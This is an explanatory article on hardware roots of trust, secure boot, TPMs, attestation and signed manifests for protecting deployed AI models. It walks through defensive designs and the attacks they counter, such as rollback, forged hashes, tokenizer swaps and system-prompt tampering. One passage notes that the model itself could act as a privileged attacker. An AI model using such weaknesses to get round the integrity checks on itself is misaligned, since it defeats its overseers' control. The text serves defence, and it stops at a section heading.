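# Hardware roots of trust and signed manifests for AI systems

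## What are a hardware root of trust, a secure element and a signed manifest?

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer that every later security check depends on. It consists of some hardware, the first code that runs on it, and the keys it holds. Designers assume it works correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip, separate from the main processor, that stores keys and performs a few cryptographic operations. Bank cards and SIM cards contain one, and manufacturers shipped more than 96 billion secure elements between 2010 and 2021. A signed manifest is a file that lists the components a machine may load and the conditions under which it may run, with a digital signature that lets anyone check who approved the list and whether it has changed since.

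Together these parts can prevent a machine from starting with unapproved software. Phones and games consoles have worked this way for years, and the same parts can also protect an AI model. Devices outside guarded buildings need this protection most. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) surveys hardware protection for small networked devices. A developer often trains a model in the cloud and sends it to such a device, where an attacker may alter its parameters, replace it with another model or insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

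A warehouse robot might carry a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 16 GB. The robot's main processor runs the operating system and the model, and sends commands to a controller that drives the motors. A secure element on the same circuit board exchanges short messages with the main processor over a slow link. The manufacturer wants the robot to move only if it is running the model the manufacturer tested, under the speed limit the warehouse has set.

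### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, so a chip with a few kilobytes of storage can hold the fingerprint of the robot's 16 GB model. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Hash functions can become less secure over time. The designs of the 1990s relied on MD5, and researchers have since learned to build pairs of files that share an MD5 hash.

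A key pair consists of two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

To sign a file, the owner hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A manifest lists the hashes of many components, so one signature covers them all.

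A machine needs no secret to check a signature, but it does need the right public key, which it has to store somewhere. Yee (1994), in *Using Secure Coprocessors*, pointed out that an ordinary workstation has no safe place for that key. An attacker who can write to the disk can replace it with their own, and the machine will then accept the attacker's signatures as genuine.

### Why something has to be assumed sound

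Suppose the robot's operating system checks the model before loading it. Someone who has altered the operating system can delete the check, so an earlier program, the bootloader, has to check the operating system. Something must check the bootloader in turn, and the chain of checks ends only at a component that nothing checks. Such a component is called a root of trust, and one definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The reason for putting it in hardware, according to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), is that malware then cannot tamper with its functions.

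Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, wrote the argument as a recurrence. Number the layers of a computer from 0 upwards, let Iᵢ stand for the statement that layer i is intact, and let Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁) be the result when layer i verifies the layer above it. Then:

I₀ = true
Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ AND Vᵢ(Lᵢ₊₁)

A layer is intact only if the layer below is intact and has verified it before handing over control. If one check fails, neither the layer being checked nor any layer above it counts as intact. The lowest layer is assumed to be intact without verification. In this design, that assumption covered the motherboard, the processor and part of the start-up code.

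That assumption can fail. Yee described a "double-entry" disk controller that supplies the genuine files during the check and different files for execution, so every signature verifies but the machine runs the attacker's code. Yee saw no completely reliable way to detect such a controller.

A trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a given security claim to hold. It is usually much larger than the root of trust, since it also includes the checking code in every later layer. Designers try to keep both small, because a small program is easier to inspect and has fewer places for a mistake.

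### From secure coprocessors to the TPM

Work on such hardware began at IBM in the 1980s with Abyss, a project that aimed to prevent software piracy. Yee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, built on it in a 1994 thesis. The thesis describes a secure coprocessor that has a processor, start-up code and memory inside a shield, and erases its memory if anyone breaks in. The coprocessor stores a list of the host computer's system programs with their hashes. If it gains control first when the machine resets, it can check the programs on the disk against the list and decide whether the main processor may boot. The list is similar to a later manifest, but it relies on protected storage instead of a signature.

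Arbaugh and colleagues credited Yee with the first presentation of secure boot, but objected that most computers would need a complete redesign for a coprocessor to take control first. Their system, AEGIS, put the checks into the ordinary start-up code of a PC and added an inexpensive memory board. The prototype was not yet complete, so they used published benchmarks to estimate that the checks would add about 0.17 seconds to the start-up of a PC with a 90 MHz processor. AEGIS also replaced a failed component with a good copy from the board or a trusted server, because an attacker could easily disable a machine that only refused to start. The conference version appeared in May 1997. A year later, *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998) reported a prototype on Intel processors.

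According to the project page *Secure Coprocessors Research*, in the summer of 1997 IBM announced the 4758, a commercial secure coprocessor that used many of the Carnegie Mellon ideas. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) describes how the device's circuits erase its secrets when they detect signs of penetration, extreme temperature, voltage variation or radiation. Hardware does this because software would react too slowly.

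The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, was designed as a cheaper, more limited chip for every PC. An industry consortium, later named the Trusted Computing Group, wrote the standard, and the first version to reach customers came out in 2003. In the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Dave Grawrock, who chaired the working group, recalls that at first "we didn't know what we were building" and that some companies and governments expected the chip to do harm. That dispute has never quite ended, and Windows 11 now requires a TPM.

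### Four parts that people often confuse

A secure element is general-purpose protected storage. The robot's manufacturer can load keys and often a small program into it. It receives only what other parts send it and cannot read the main processor's memory. If the main processor reports a hash for the model, the secure element can compare that hash with the manifest, but it cannot confirm that the report is true.

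A TPM may use very similar silicon, but a standard fixes its commands, and the machine's start-up code reports each stage of the boot to it. Microsoft's *The Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* calls it far more powerful than a "smart-card on the motherboard" for this reason. A TPM records these reports, signs the record, and releases keys when the record matches the expected values, but it does not halt the processor. TPMs also vary in how well they resist physical tampering. Some are separate tamper-resistant chips, while others are functions inside a larger chip or programs that run on the main processor.

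A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the main processor that isolates code and data from the operating system and from the machine's operator. Examples include Arm's TrustZone, which is common in phones and embedded boards, and Intel's TDX, which is for servers. A TEE runs at the speed of the main processor, and some kinds can use many gigabytes of memory, so unlike a secure element, it could in principle hold the model itself.

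A root of trust built into the main chip usually consists of start-up code fixed in silicon at the factory and one-time-programmable bits that hold the hash of the manufacturer's public key. It is the only one of these parts that always runs before any replaceable software.

| Part | What information reaches it | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element | Messages from other chips | Any operation that needs its key, its answer or its signal | False reports from the main processor |
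| TPM | The hashes that each boot stage reports | Release of a protected key after a changed start-up | The start-up itself |
| TEE | Its own code and data, and whatever outside software passes in | The operating system reading or altering its memory | In most server designs, the operating system withholding input or processor time |
| Root of trust in the main chip | The first software it loads | Execution of that software if the signature is wrong | Anything that happens after it hands over control |

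One machine often contains several of these.

### One start-up, step by step

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which each stage checks the signature of the next and stops if the check fails. On the robot, it might run as follows.

1. Power reaches the main processor, which runs the fixed code in its silicon. This code loads the bootloader from storage, checks the manufacturer's signature on it and starts it.
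2. The bootloader checks the signature on the operating system and starts it.
3. The operating system reads the manifest, hashes the 16 GB model file and the control software, and compares the results with the list.
4. The secure element verifies the signature on the manifest, compares the hashes that the main processor reports, and enables the motors. (This is one of several ways to make a refusal effective.)

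If someone has changed a single parameter of the model, the hash in step 3 no longer matches and the robot stays still.

Measured boot records the same hashes without stopping. Give the robot a TPM as well. Before each stage starts the next, it sends the next stage's hash to the TPM, which updates a register by a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the component)

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. A malicious bootloader therefore cannot remove its own trace, because the previous stage recorded the bootloader's hash before running it. The final value depends on every component and on their order.

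*Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, by Parno, McCune and Perrig, distinguishes between using knowledge of a computer's state on the computer itself and communicating that state to someone elsewhere. Attestation does the second, so that someone else can check the record. The warehouse's server sends the robot a fresh random number. The TPM signs the register values together with that number, using a private key that stays inside the chip, and the server compares the values with those it expects. The random number prevents the robot from replaying an old answer. If its model had been changed, the robot would still start, but the server would give it no work.

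Sealing uses the record locally. The TPM encrypts data, such as the key to the robot's storage, and decrypts it only when the registers show the expected software.

### Three claims

When people say a machine is secure because it has secure boot, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The sequence above ensures that only approved code starts, as long as the root of trust is sound, the signing key has stayed private and the checking code has no exploitable bugs.

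Checks at start-up cannot ensure that approved code stays in charge. An hour after a perfect start, a flaw in the robot's camera driver might let a specially made image take over the operating system. The files on disk would still match the manifest, and the TPM's registers would still hold the values recorded at start-up. In AEGIS, Arbaugh and colleagues left security after the boot to the operating system. The IBM 4758 went somewhat further, with hardware locks that make the start-up code read-only until the next reset, so an intruder in the running system cannot corrupt the next start. But Dyer and colleagues acknowledged that the design "does not permit runtime recovery from runtime corruption".

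A signature establishes only that the holder of a key signed certain bytes, not that the approved system behaves well. Arbaugh and colleagues wrote that the process of vetting components before signing still had to be worked out, and postponed it. Vetting a model is harder than vetting a bootloader because nobody can read 8 billion parameters and predict what the robot will do when a person steps out from behind a shelf. Evidence on that has to come from testing and from research on the model. The hardware provides some assurance that the model in the warehouse is the one the manufacturer tested.

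### Three attackers

Whether any of the claims holds depends on the attacker. The weakest attacker is unprivileged software, such as an ordinary program on the robot, which can do only what the operating system allows. A check inside the operating system may be enough to contain it.

An attacker with full privileges, whether software or an operator, controls the operating system. Such an attacker can delete that check, replace files and send the secure element false hashes, but cannot rewrite the code in the silicon or read the keys in the secure element. TEEs exist largely to protect against this kind of attacker.

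A person holding the device can open the case, swap parts and attach instruments. Yee noted that such a person can use a logic analyser to listen to the traffic between processor and memory, even when a secure coprocessor has ensured a correct boot. Tamper resistance makes further attacks harder but never impossible. Yee assumed that the coprocessor was secure, but acknowledged that a very large company or a government might be able to break it.

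An AI system may be either of the first two attackers. The robot's model normally produces output that another program turns into motor commands, so it is software without privileges. If the warehouse lets the model install updates as an administrator, or if the model finds a flaw in the operating system, it has full privileges. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi consider adversaries who reach a device from outside and change the model on it. When the model is the adversary, its hash still matches the manifest, the signature is valid, and the robot starts as its designers intended, because nobody has changed anything.

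## How can a secure element stop a system from starting?

A secure element can stop a system from starting only if it controls something the system needs. This can be the main processor's reset signal, the step from one program to the next, a decryption key, or an approval for each piece of software. Real machines often combine several of these. The warehouse robot's secure element controls the motors, and enables them at startup only if the reported hashes match the manifest. If it only returned the result, altered software on the main processor could ignore a failed comparison.

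### Holding the processor in reset

A processor executes nothing while its reset signal is active. When the signal ends, the processor fetches its first instructions from a flash memory chip on the circuit board. This chip holds the firmware, which sets up the hardware and loads the operating system. A security chip that controls both the reset signal and access to the flash can check the firmware before any of it runs.

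Google designed its first Titan chips for this purpose in 2014 and now uses them across its data centres. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes the sequence.

1. The machine receives power. Titan keeps the main processor in reset and runs its own start-up code from read-only memory.
2. Titan tests its own memory for tampering.
3. The read-only code verifies the signature on Titan's firmware and loads it.
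4. Titan's firmware verifies the signature on the main processor's firmware. Until that succeeds, Titan blocks the main processor from reading the flash.
5. Titan releases the reset signal, and the main processor starts.
6. The main processor loads further software and can send Titan the hashes.

The wiring makes the check hard to avoid. McCune and Altherr (2017), in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement*, explain that Titan sits on the wires between the processor and the flash, so every read of the firmware passes through it. A TPM usually sits to one side, where software can ignore it until the software needs a key from it.

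The SPI bus, the simple serial link used in this arrangement, was not designed to have a chip in the middle. Google's engineers had to run it more slowly to give Titan time to decide, which lengthens the first read of the firmware. They also kept two copies of the firmware so that Titan could write and verify an update while the machine was still running the old version. This roughly doubles the flash space needed. Network cards and other peripherals must respond within a fixed time after power-on, and with the slower bus they only narrowly met that deadline. McCune and Altherr were unsure at first whether the design would be reliable enough for production, so their early boards could also work without Titan.

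Microsoft's Cerberus chip sits in the same position, according to Frazelle's *Securing the Boot Process*. It checks firmware against a Platform Firmware Manifest, a list of versions Microsoft has authorised. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes a further check over the network, in which the chip supplies measurements to an attestation service that admits only trusted machines to the Azure cloud.

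### A chain of signature checks

Titan's signature check covers the firmware in one flash chip, so software that loads later needs its own checks, which secure boot provides. Arm's *Boot process* describes a chain of signature checks for Zena CSS, a design for vehicle computers in which a small security processor starts first.

1. The security processor runs code from read-only memory. This code copies the next program out of one-time-programmable memory and checks its hash.
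2. That program decrypts and validates a larger bootloader from flash.
3. The bootloader reads a public key from flash, hashes it, and compares the result with a hash in one-time-programmable memory. If they match, it uses the key to check signatures.
4. The bootloader authenticates the software for the "safety island", a separate group of processor cores, and starts it. It then authenticates the main processor's first program.
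5. The security processor notifies the safety island, which turns on the main processor.
6. The main processor loads its remaining firmware in stages, ending with a bootloader called U-Boot. U-Boot verifies the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, before Linux starts.

Storing a hash of the public key saves scarce one-time-programmable memory. The 3,072-bit RSA key in Arm's example takes up at least 384 bytes, while its SHA-256 hash takes up 32.

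The start of the chain has to resist change. Apple fixes its Boot ROM, the first code its devices run, in the chip during fabrication. In the OpenTitan chip design, the hardware also allows only the read-only code to execute at power-on, according to Open Se Cura's documentation. That code can read the flash to check signatures, but the processor cannot yet run anything stored there.

A chain of trust protects only the software it verifies. Arm's design verifies the kernel only in the configuration without a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems side by side). The operating system loads an AI model later, as an ordinary file, so the robot's manufacturer would have to add a check for the model.

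The checks also depend on keeping the private signing key secret. Arm publishes a private key with its example software for developers to test with, and warns them never to use it in a product. A robot that shipped with that key would perform every check correctly and still accept software from anyone, because anyone could sign software with it.

### Withholding a key

A TPM cannot hold the processor in reset, but it can withhold a key from a machine that has started with the wrong software. It relies on the register described earlier. Write H for the hash function, || for joining two strings, and "measurement" for the hash of a component. The update rule is then:

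new = H(old || measurement)

Take a boot with three stages whose correct hashes are m₁, m₂ and m₃. The register starts at a known value R₀, and the TPM computes:

R₁ = H(R₀ || m₁)
R₂ = H(R₁ || m₂)
R₃ = H(R₂ || m₃)

The manufacturer can work out R₃ in advance. Now suppose an attacker replaces stage 2 with a program whose hash is m₂′. Stage 1 is still genuine and records m₂′ before starting the new program, so the register holds R₂′ = H(R₁ || m₂′) instead of R₂. The attacker's program now controls the machine and can send the TPM any measurement x it likes. To reach the expected final value, it needs an x for which:

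H(R₂′ || x) = R₃

With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a value that would bring the register to the expected result, and guessing would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Sending the genuine m₂ does not help, because the register already includes m₂′. A restart clears the register, but stage 1 then records m₂′ again.

This argument assumes that the first measurement comes from code the attacker cannot change. An attacker who controls that code can send m₁, m₂ and m₃ in the right order, reach R₃, and run something else. The TPM cannot detect this, so measured boot also has to begin with read-only code or with a chip such as Titan.

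The manufacturer seals a secret to this boot by making R₃ the condition for decrypting it. If someone has tampered with a driver, the machine can't decrypt the secret but can still start, although Rajwade (2026) writes in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* that a TPM "refuses to validate the boot" in that case.

Google uses sealing throughout its data centres, with Titan instead of a TPM. Each server needs a private key and a certificate to identify itself to other servers. When Google updates a server, a central service requests an encryption key from Titan that works only with the intended software versions. The service checks that the policy is correct, issues the server a new credential, and encrypts it with that key. At the next start, Titan makes the credential available only if the measurements match. Google Cloud says that a server running the wrong software gets no work until an automated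 system repairs it. Other servers don't need a separate report on a server's software, because its use of the credential is evidence that it started correctly.

The robot's manufacturer could also encrypt the 16 GB model file and seal the key to the tested software, so that the secure element releases the key only when that software is running. This is harder to bypass than a refusal that the operating system must enforce, because an attacker who has altered the operating system can delete the enforcing code but still can't decrypt the file without the key.

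Withholding a key works only if the attacker has no other way to obtain what the key protects. If the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters), the attacker can load an unencrypted copy. The attacker can also do this if someone has copied the decrypted model from the robot's memory even once after a normal start. A credential is easier to protect over time because its issuer can replace it. For example, Google revokes a server's old credential when it issues a new one.

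### Approving each image before it loads

A modern processor or AI chip contains many smaller processors, each with its own firmware. The industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that manufacturers build into such chips. Google adopted it partly because an attacker can tamper with the slow SPI bus that connects an external chip such as Titan. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Caliptra's role in CPUs, GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips).

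Caliptra's documentation sets out how the surrounding chip obtains approval for its firmware images.

1. The chip sends Caliptra a signed manifest that contains the hashes of the approved images, using a command called SET_AUTH_MANIFEST.
2. Caliptra verifies the signatures.
3. For each image, the chip sends a second command, AUTHORIZE_AND_STASH.
4. Caliptra looks for the image's hash in the manifest and authorises the image if the hash is there.

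CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* specifies public keys for both the chip's vendor and its owner. Each party has one conventional key and one designed to withstand quantum computers, and these must be endorsed with keys that Caliptra already accepts. For updates to a device's own firmware, CHIPS Alliance also describes a double signature, in which the manufacturer vouches that the firmware is genuine and the owner decides whether to install it.

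Caliptra's response can stop an image from running only if the code that requested approval waits for the response and acts on it. For earlier signature-checking commands, Caliptra's documentation leaves it to the vendor to build a secure environment to check and then run firmware. Relying on the requesting code may be enough if that code is small and has passed a signature check, but if an attacker has altered it, the images can run without approval.

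### What a chip on a slow bus can check

The robot's secure element has a similar problem and a much slower connection. Many secure elements use a two-wire link called I²C, often at 400 kbit/s. Sending the whole model over it would take:

16 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits
1.28 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 400,000 bits per second = 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days

Hashing the file inside the secure element is impractical because the link is too slow. Even at 50 Mbit/s, the transfer would take about 43 minutes at every start. The secure element's small memory is not a problem, since a hash function can process a file piece by piece.

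The main processor therefore computes the hash and sends only the 32-byte result, which takes less than a millisecond. The secure element cannot check where those 32 bytes came from. An altered operating system can copy the correct hash from the manifest, which is not secret, send it to the secure element, and then load a different model. The comparison is reliable only if an earlier check has verified that the hashing code is genuine.

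*BeagleY-AI*, from the security company Thistle, explains how to add an Infineon OPTIGA Trust M secure element to the small single-board computer of that name. The user has Thistle's online service sign the Linux kernel, writes the matching public key into the secure element, and replaces the U-Boot bootloader on the memory card with Thistle's version. At the next start, the new U-Boot uses the secure element to verify the kernel's signature before starting Linux.

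Thistle says the board "will now only boot kernels signed with your project's private key", which is true as long as the board runs Thistle's U-Boot. None of the steps makes the board's read-only code verify U-Boot, which is stored on a removable card beside a backup of the original. Someone who can write to the card could restore the original U-Boot, and the board would then start without using the secure element.

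Locking the stored public key is also optional in these instructions. If the user doesn't lock it, privileged software may be able to replace it with an attacker's key. The secure element can solve Yee's problem of where to keep a public key safely, but the code that uses the key also needs protection.

The designer could improve the system by encrypting the model and keeping the decryption key in the secure element. An attacker who restored the original U-Boot would then have a running board but couldn't read the model. But a more careful attacker could write a bootloader that sends the secure element the same messages as Thistle's version, including a correct hash, and receive the key. To prevent this, the designer also needs a trustworthy first measurement, either from read-only code in the main processor or from a chip that reads the firmware directly, as Titan does.

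### Preventing a return to old versions

A signature remains valid after someone discovers a flaw in the signed software. An attacker may therefore be able to carry out a rollback attack by installing last year's bootloader, which the manufacturer signed, and exploiting a bug that this year's version fixes.

The usual defence is a counter that can only increase. The checking code rejects any firmware image with a version number lower than the counter. Arm's design accepts only firmware at least as new as the last version it authenticated. Microchip's *Firmware Image Validation* describes a counter stored in eFuses, tiny links in a chip that an electric current changes permanently. An attacker who rewrites the flash memory cannot restore the fuses.

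If each increase of the counter uses up a fuse, a chip can support only a limited number of increases, so a manufacturer may reserve them for security fixes. If the counter rises before the new version has started successfully, and that version turns out to be faulty, the machine can no longer return to the version that worked.

For Titan's own firmware, Google binds keys to version numbers. Firmware of version v can obtain the keys for version v and all earlier versions, but none for later ones. A simple construction with this property derives each key from the next:

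Kᵥ₋₁ = H(Kᵥ)

Anyone with Kᵥ, the key for firmware version v, can hash it repeatedly to obtain the older keys, but cannot reverse the hash to obtain a newer one. Updated firmware can therefore still read data that an older version encrypted. After fixing a serious flaw, Google issues new server credentials that only the new version's key can decrypt. Vulnerable firmware might still start, but it cannot use the new credentials.

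### When a check fails

A system fails closed if it stays off whenever a check does not succeed. This is the safer choice against an attacker, but it also turns ordinary faults into outages. The robot's model contains 128 billion bits, and an uncorrected storage error in one of them changes the hash just as sabotage would.

The strictest designs can leave a machine permanently unusable. Intel's Boot Guard stores the manufacturer's public key in one-time-programmable fuses, and the manufacturer cannot switch the feature off later. Frazelle writes that an owner who tried to install different firmware, such as the open-source coreboot, would "brick the board". Frazelle objects that buyers cannot choose the firmware that runs on their own hardware.

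NIST's firmware guidelines call for recovery as well as protection and detection. Titan can switch between two copies of the firmware, and Google Cloud says its latest designs can rebuild an entire machine from a single working Titan chip. Caliptra 2.0 also supports a recovery boot, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). The recovery software needs the same checks as everything else. If it accepts unsigned files, an attacker can trigger a failure and get in through the recovery process.

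An attacker may also want to keep the machine from starting. Google Cloud lists the deliberate installation of defective firmware among the threats to its servers, and Titan verifies each firmware update before it reaches the flash memory. If a server fails, Google can move its work to nearby machines. A warehouse with only one robot has no spare, although a robot that does not move usually causes only a delay.

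Blocking startup safely is harder in a vehicle, because the computer may restart while the vehicle is moving. In Arm's design, the safety island starts before the main processor and keeps running if only the main processor has to restart. A manufacturer could use the safety island to bring the vehicle to a safe stop while the main processor stays off, so that a failed check blocks the AI model without disabling the brakes.

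### Which AI machines start this way today

Large AI services already use these methods, mainly to protect customers' data and the machines. The details come mostly from the companies that build them.

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use Apple's own chips and the same Secure Boot process as the iPhone. A server can run only code listed in its "trust cache", which Apple signs and approves for that server. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list. The technology that protects Apple's system files also protects the integrity of the model.

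The user's device then checks that the approved measurements appear in a public log, and it encrypts each request so that only servers with those measurements can read it. Apple also publishes the software images, so outside researchers can inspect the software that was measured. Few other descriptions of AI servers include this kind of evidence.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with the TDX trusted execution environment, and Google's Titan chip. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, so a flaw or a dishonest insider at one company should not be enough to expose that data. Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

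Google protects its TPUs in a similar way. Google says its Titanium security architecture, which includes Titan, has extended to TPU hardware since the sixth generation, Trillium. These chips run Private AI Compute, a service that The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) covered at launch. According to Google, only attested workloads run on the service's trusted servers, and administrators cannot access them. Google describes the TPU platform's security as "comparable to" that of a typical trusted execution environment, so the two may differ in some ways.

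NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rely more on attestation. Rajwade explains that NVIDIA burns a unique identity into each H100 chip during manufacture. The GPU uses this identity to produce a report on its state, which customers can check through an NVIDIA service before sending any work. For Apple's expanded service, NVIDIA supplies its newer Blackwell GPUs with "Confidential Computing", its name for hardware protection of data in use. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google combines this with Intel's TDX to protect the whole path from CPU to GPU.

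The combination is necessary because the GPU cannot yet protect itself without the CPU. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, so if that environment fails, the GPU's protection is in doubt too. They add that makers of commercial systems exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

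A draft standard published in March 2026 describes what AI accelerators (GPUs, TPUs and similar chips) would need at Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The requirements apply to "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a data centre where a company keeps its most sensitive models.

| Subject | What the accelerator must do |
|---|---|
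| Start-up | Verify its own boot from a hardware root of trust and keep the measurements for attestation |
| Firmware | Reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host computer |
| Other code | Verify a signature on all code before running it, including small programs for single operations |
| Keys | Store keys in a dedicated secure element that the host cannot access |
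| Identity | Prove its identity and firmware to others, and authenticate other accelerators without relying on the host |
| Memory | Block the host from regions that hold sensitive data, under the accelerator's own control |

These requirements would move the decision about what runs from the host into the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop and urge AI companies to approach chip makers while new designs are still early. They hope to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029, but list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

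Signature checks also do not prevent what the draft calls a composition attack. A compromised host could run small operations, each with a valid signature, in an order that copies secret data out of the accelerator. One possible remedy is for the firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. Another is to merge many operations into larger programs and verify each program as a whole. The draft leaves open whether either remedy is feasible for everyday work such as training.

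## What does the manifest of an AI system have to cover?

The warehouse robot can load exactly the weights that the manufacturer tested and still behave in untested ways, because its behaviour also depends on its written instructions, the programs it may call, the speed limit and several other files. An attacker who can change one of these may not need to change the weights. The manifest therefore has to list everything that shaped the tested behaviour. It also has to state which machine it applies to, how long it is valid and who must approve it.

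### A sample manifest for the robot

| Field | Sample entry | What an attacker gains if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Hashes of the bootloader and the motor controller's firmware | Control before later checks run, or motors that ignore the speed limit |
| Operating system | Hashes of the kernel, drivers and control software | The ability to delete every check the operating system makes |
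| Model weights | 16 GB in 4 MB blocks, with one hash for the whole file | A different model, or the same one with a few altered parameters |
| Tokenizer and settings | Hash of each file | A genuine model that receives the wrong words |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | New standing instructions |
| Tool list | Hash of each tool's description, permissions and program | New tools, such as one that opens the loading-bay doors |
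| Rule file | Hash of the file that sets the speed limit at 1.5 m/s | A higher speed limit |
| Device identity | Manufacturer, model, hardware revision and serial number | The use of a manifest meant for another robot |
| Version | Release 47; refuse anything below 45 | An old release with a known flaw |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 | A robot that accepts an outdated release because it has not heard of a newer one |
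| Signers | Three of the manufacturer's five keys, and the warehouse's key | Full control with one stolen key |

The tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number, because the model works only with numbers. Suppose an attacker swaps the entries for "stop" and "go". When a worker tells the robot to stop, the model receives the number it learned for "go", even though all 8 billion parameters still match their hash. The system prompt, the text that the model receives before any request, is even easier to attack, because an attacker needs only a text editor to delete the sentence "slow down near people".

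Tools are programs the model can call. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that every call is an action under the AI system's own credentials, with access to other systems. The manifest needs to cover each tool's program and permissions, because otherwise an attacker could change what a tool does while keeping its name. If the tool runs on another company's server, the manifest can fix the server's address and public key, but the company can still change the program.

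The device identity prevents an attacker from using a genuine manifest on the wrong device. For example, one robot may have approval to drive faster in a fenced area without people. If its manifest names no device, an attacker can copy the manifest to a robot that works among people, and every signature will verify. But identifying a chip does not establish that the rest of the machine is intact. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi warn that a device with authentic chips may still have modified or substituted parts.

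Omissions from the manifest can also let an attacker add material. In *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz describe an attacker who appends code to a genuine firmware image and then uses an existing flaw to reach it. They recommend a hash over the whole storage area, including its empty space. For the same reason, the robot's software should refuse to load any file that the manifest does not list.

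An expiry date protects a robot that has been offline for a long time. Without one, an attacker could offer the robot a release newer than the installed one but older than a known security fix, and its version counter would not block the release. The date works only if the robot has a clock that the attacker cannot set back. Moran and colleagues add that the last release for a product should not expire, because devices would otherwise stop accepting it after the manufacturer stopped issuing updates.

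The robot's secure element should also store the list of required signers and the lowest acceptable version, separately from the manifest. If the robot read the list of signers from the manifest, an attacker could write a manifest that required only the attacker's own signature.

### What existing formats cover

Four existing formats each cover part of this list.

| Format | What it lists | Link to a device | Protection against old versions | Who checks it |
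|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan boot manifest | One start-up program | Device ID, manufacturing state and life-cycle state, all optional | Security version | The chip's start-up code |
| SUIT manifest | One or more pieces of software or data | Manufacturer and device class, optionally one device | Sequence number and optional expiry | The device, at installation or start-up |
| Reference integrity manifest | Expected measurements of firmware and software | Component, device or environment | Depends on the verifier's policy | A verifier that receives the measurements |
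| OpenSSF Model Signing | Every file in a model | None | None | Whoever downloads or loads the model |

OpenTitan, the open chip design described earlier, places a manifest of 1,024 bytes at the start of each program it checks. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* includes 11 "selector bits" that specify which facts about the chip the signature depends on. Eight of them select parts of the 32-byte device ID, and the other three select manufacturing and life-cycle states. The start-up code reads the selected values from the hardware and computes:

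digest = SHA-256(selected values || program and the signed part of its manifest)

It then checks the signature against this digest. On a chip with a different ID, the digest is different and the signature fails. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that a signer can thus restrict a program to certain devices or states. For example, a test program restricted to development chips would not start on chips in finished products, even if someone leaked it.

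The SUIT manifest comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. Its name stands for Software Updates for the Internet of Things. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*, define it as a short list of commands. On the robot, the sequence might be:

1. Verify the signature before interpreting any other part of the manifest.
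2. Reject the manifest if its sequence number is too low.
3. Check that the manufacturer and device class match, and that the expiry date has not passed.
4. Hash each component and compare the result with the manifest.
5. Start the software.

A failed check normally stops the sequence. The format was still a draft in June 2026, at version 37. It is the closest of the four to the sample manifest, because a component can be any code, configuration or data, and several parties can sign the same manifest. Adding a model to the manifest takes only one more hash, although the format's designers had small devices in mind.

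The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* defines a manifest for attestation, which lists the measurements a manufacturer expects. A verifier compares these with the measurements a machine reports. As with any attestation, a mismatch does not stop the machine from starting. For PCs, the list comes in two kinds of file, according to the NSA's *Firmware Validation for a PC*. A "Base RIM" identifies its creator and protects the integrity of the accompanying "Support RIMs".

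### Signing a model

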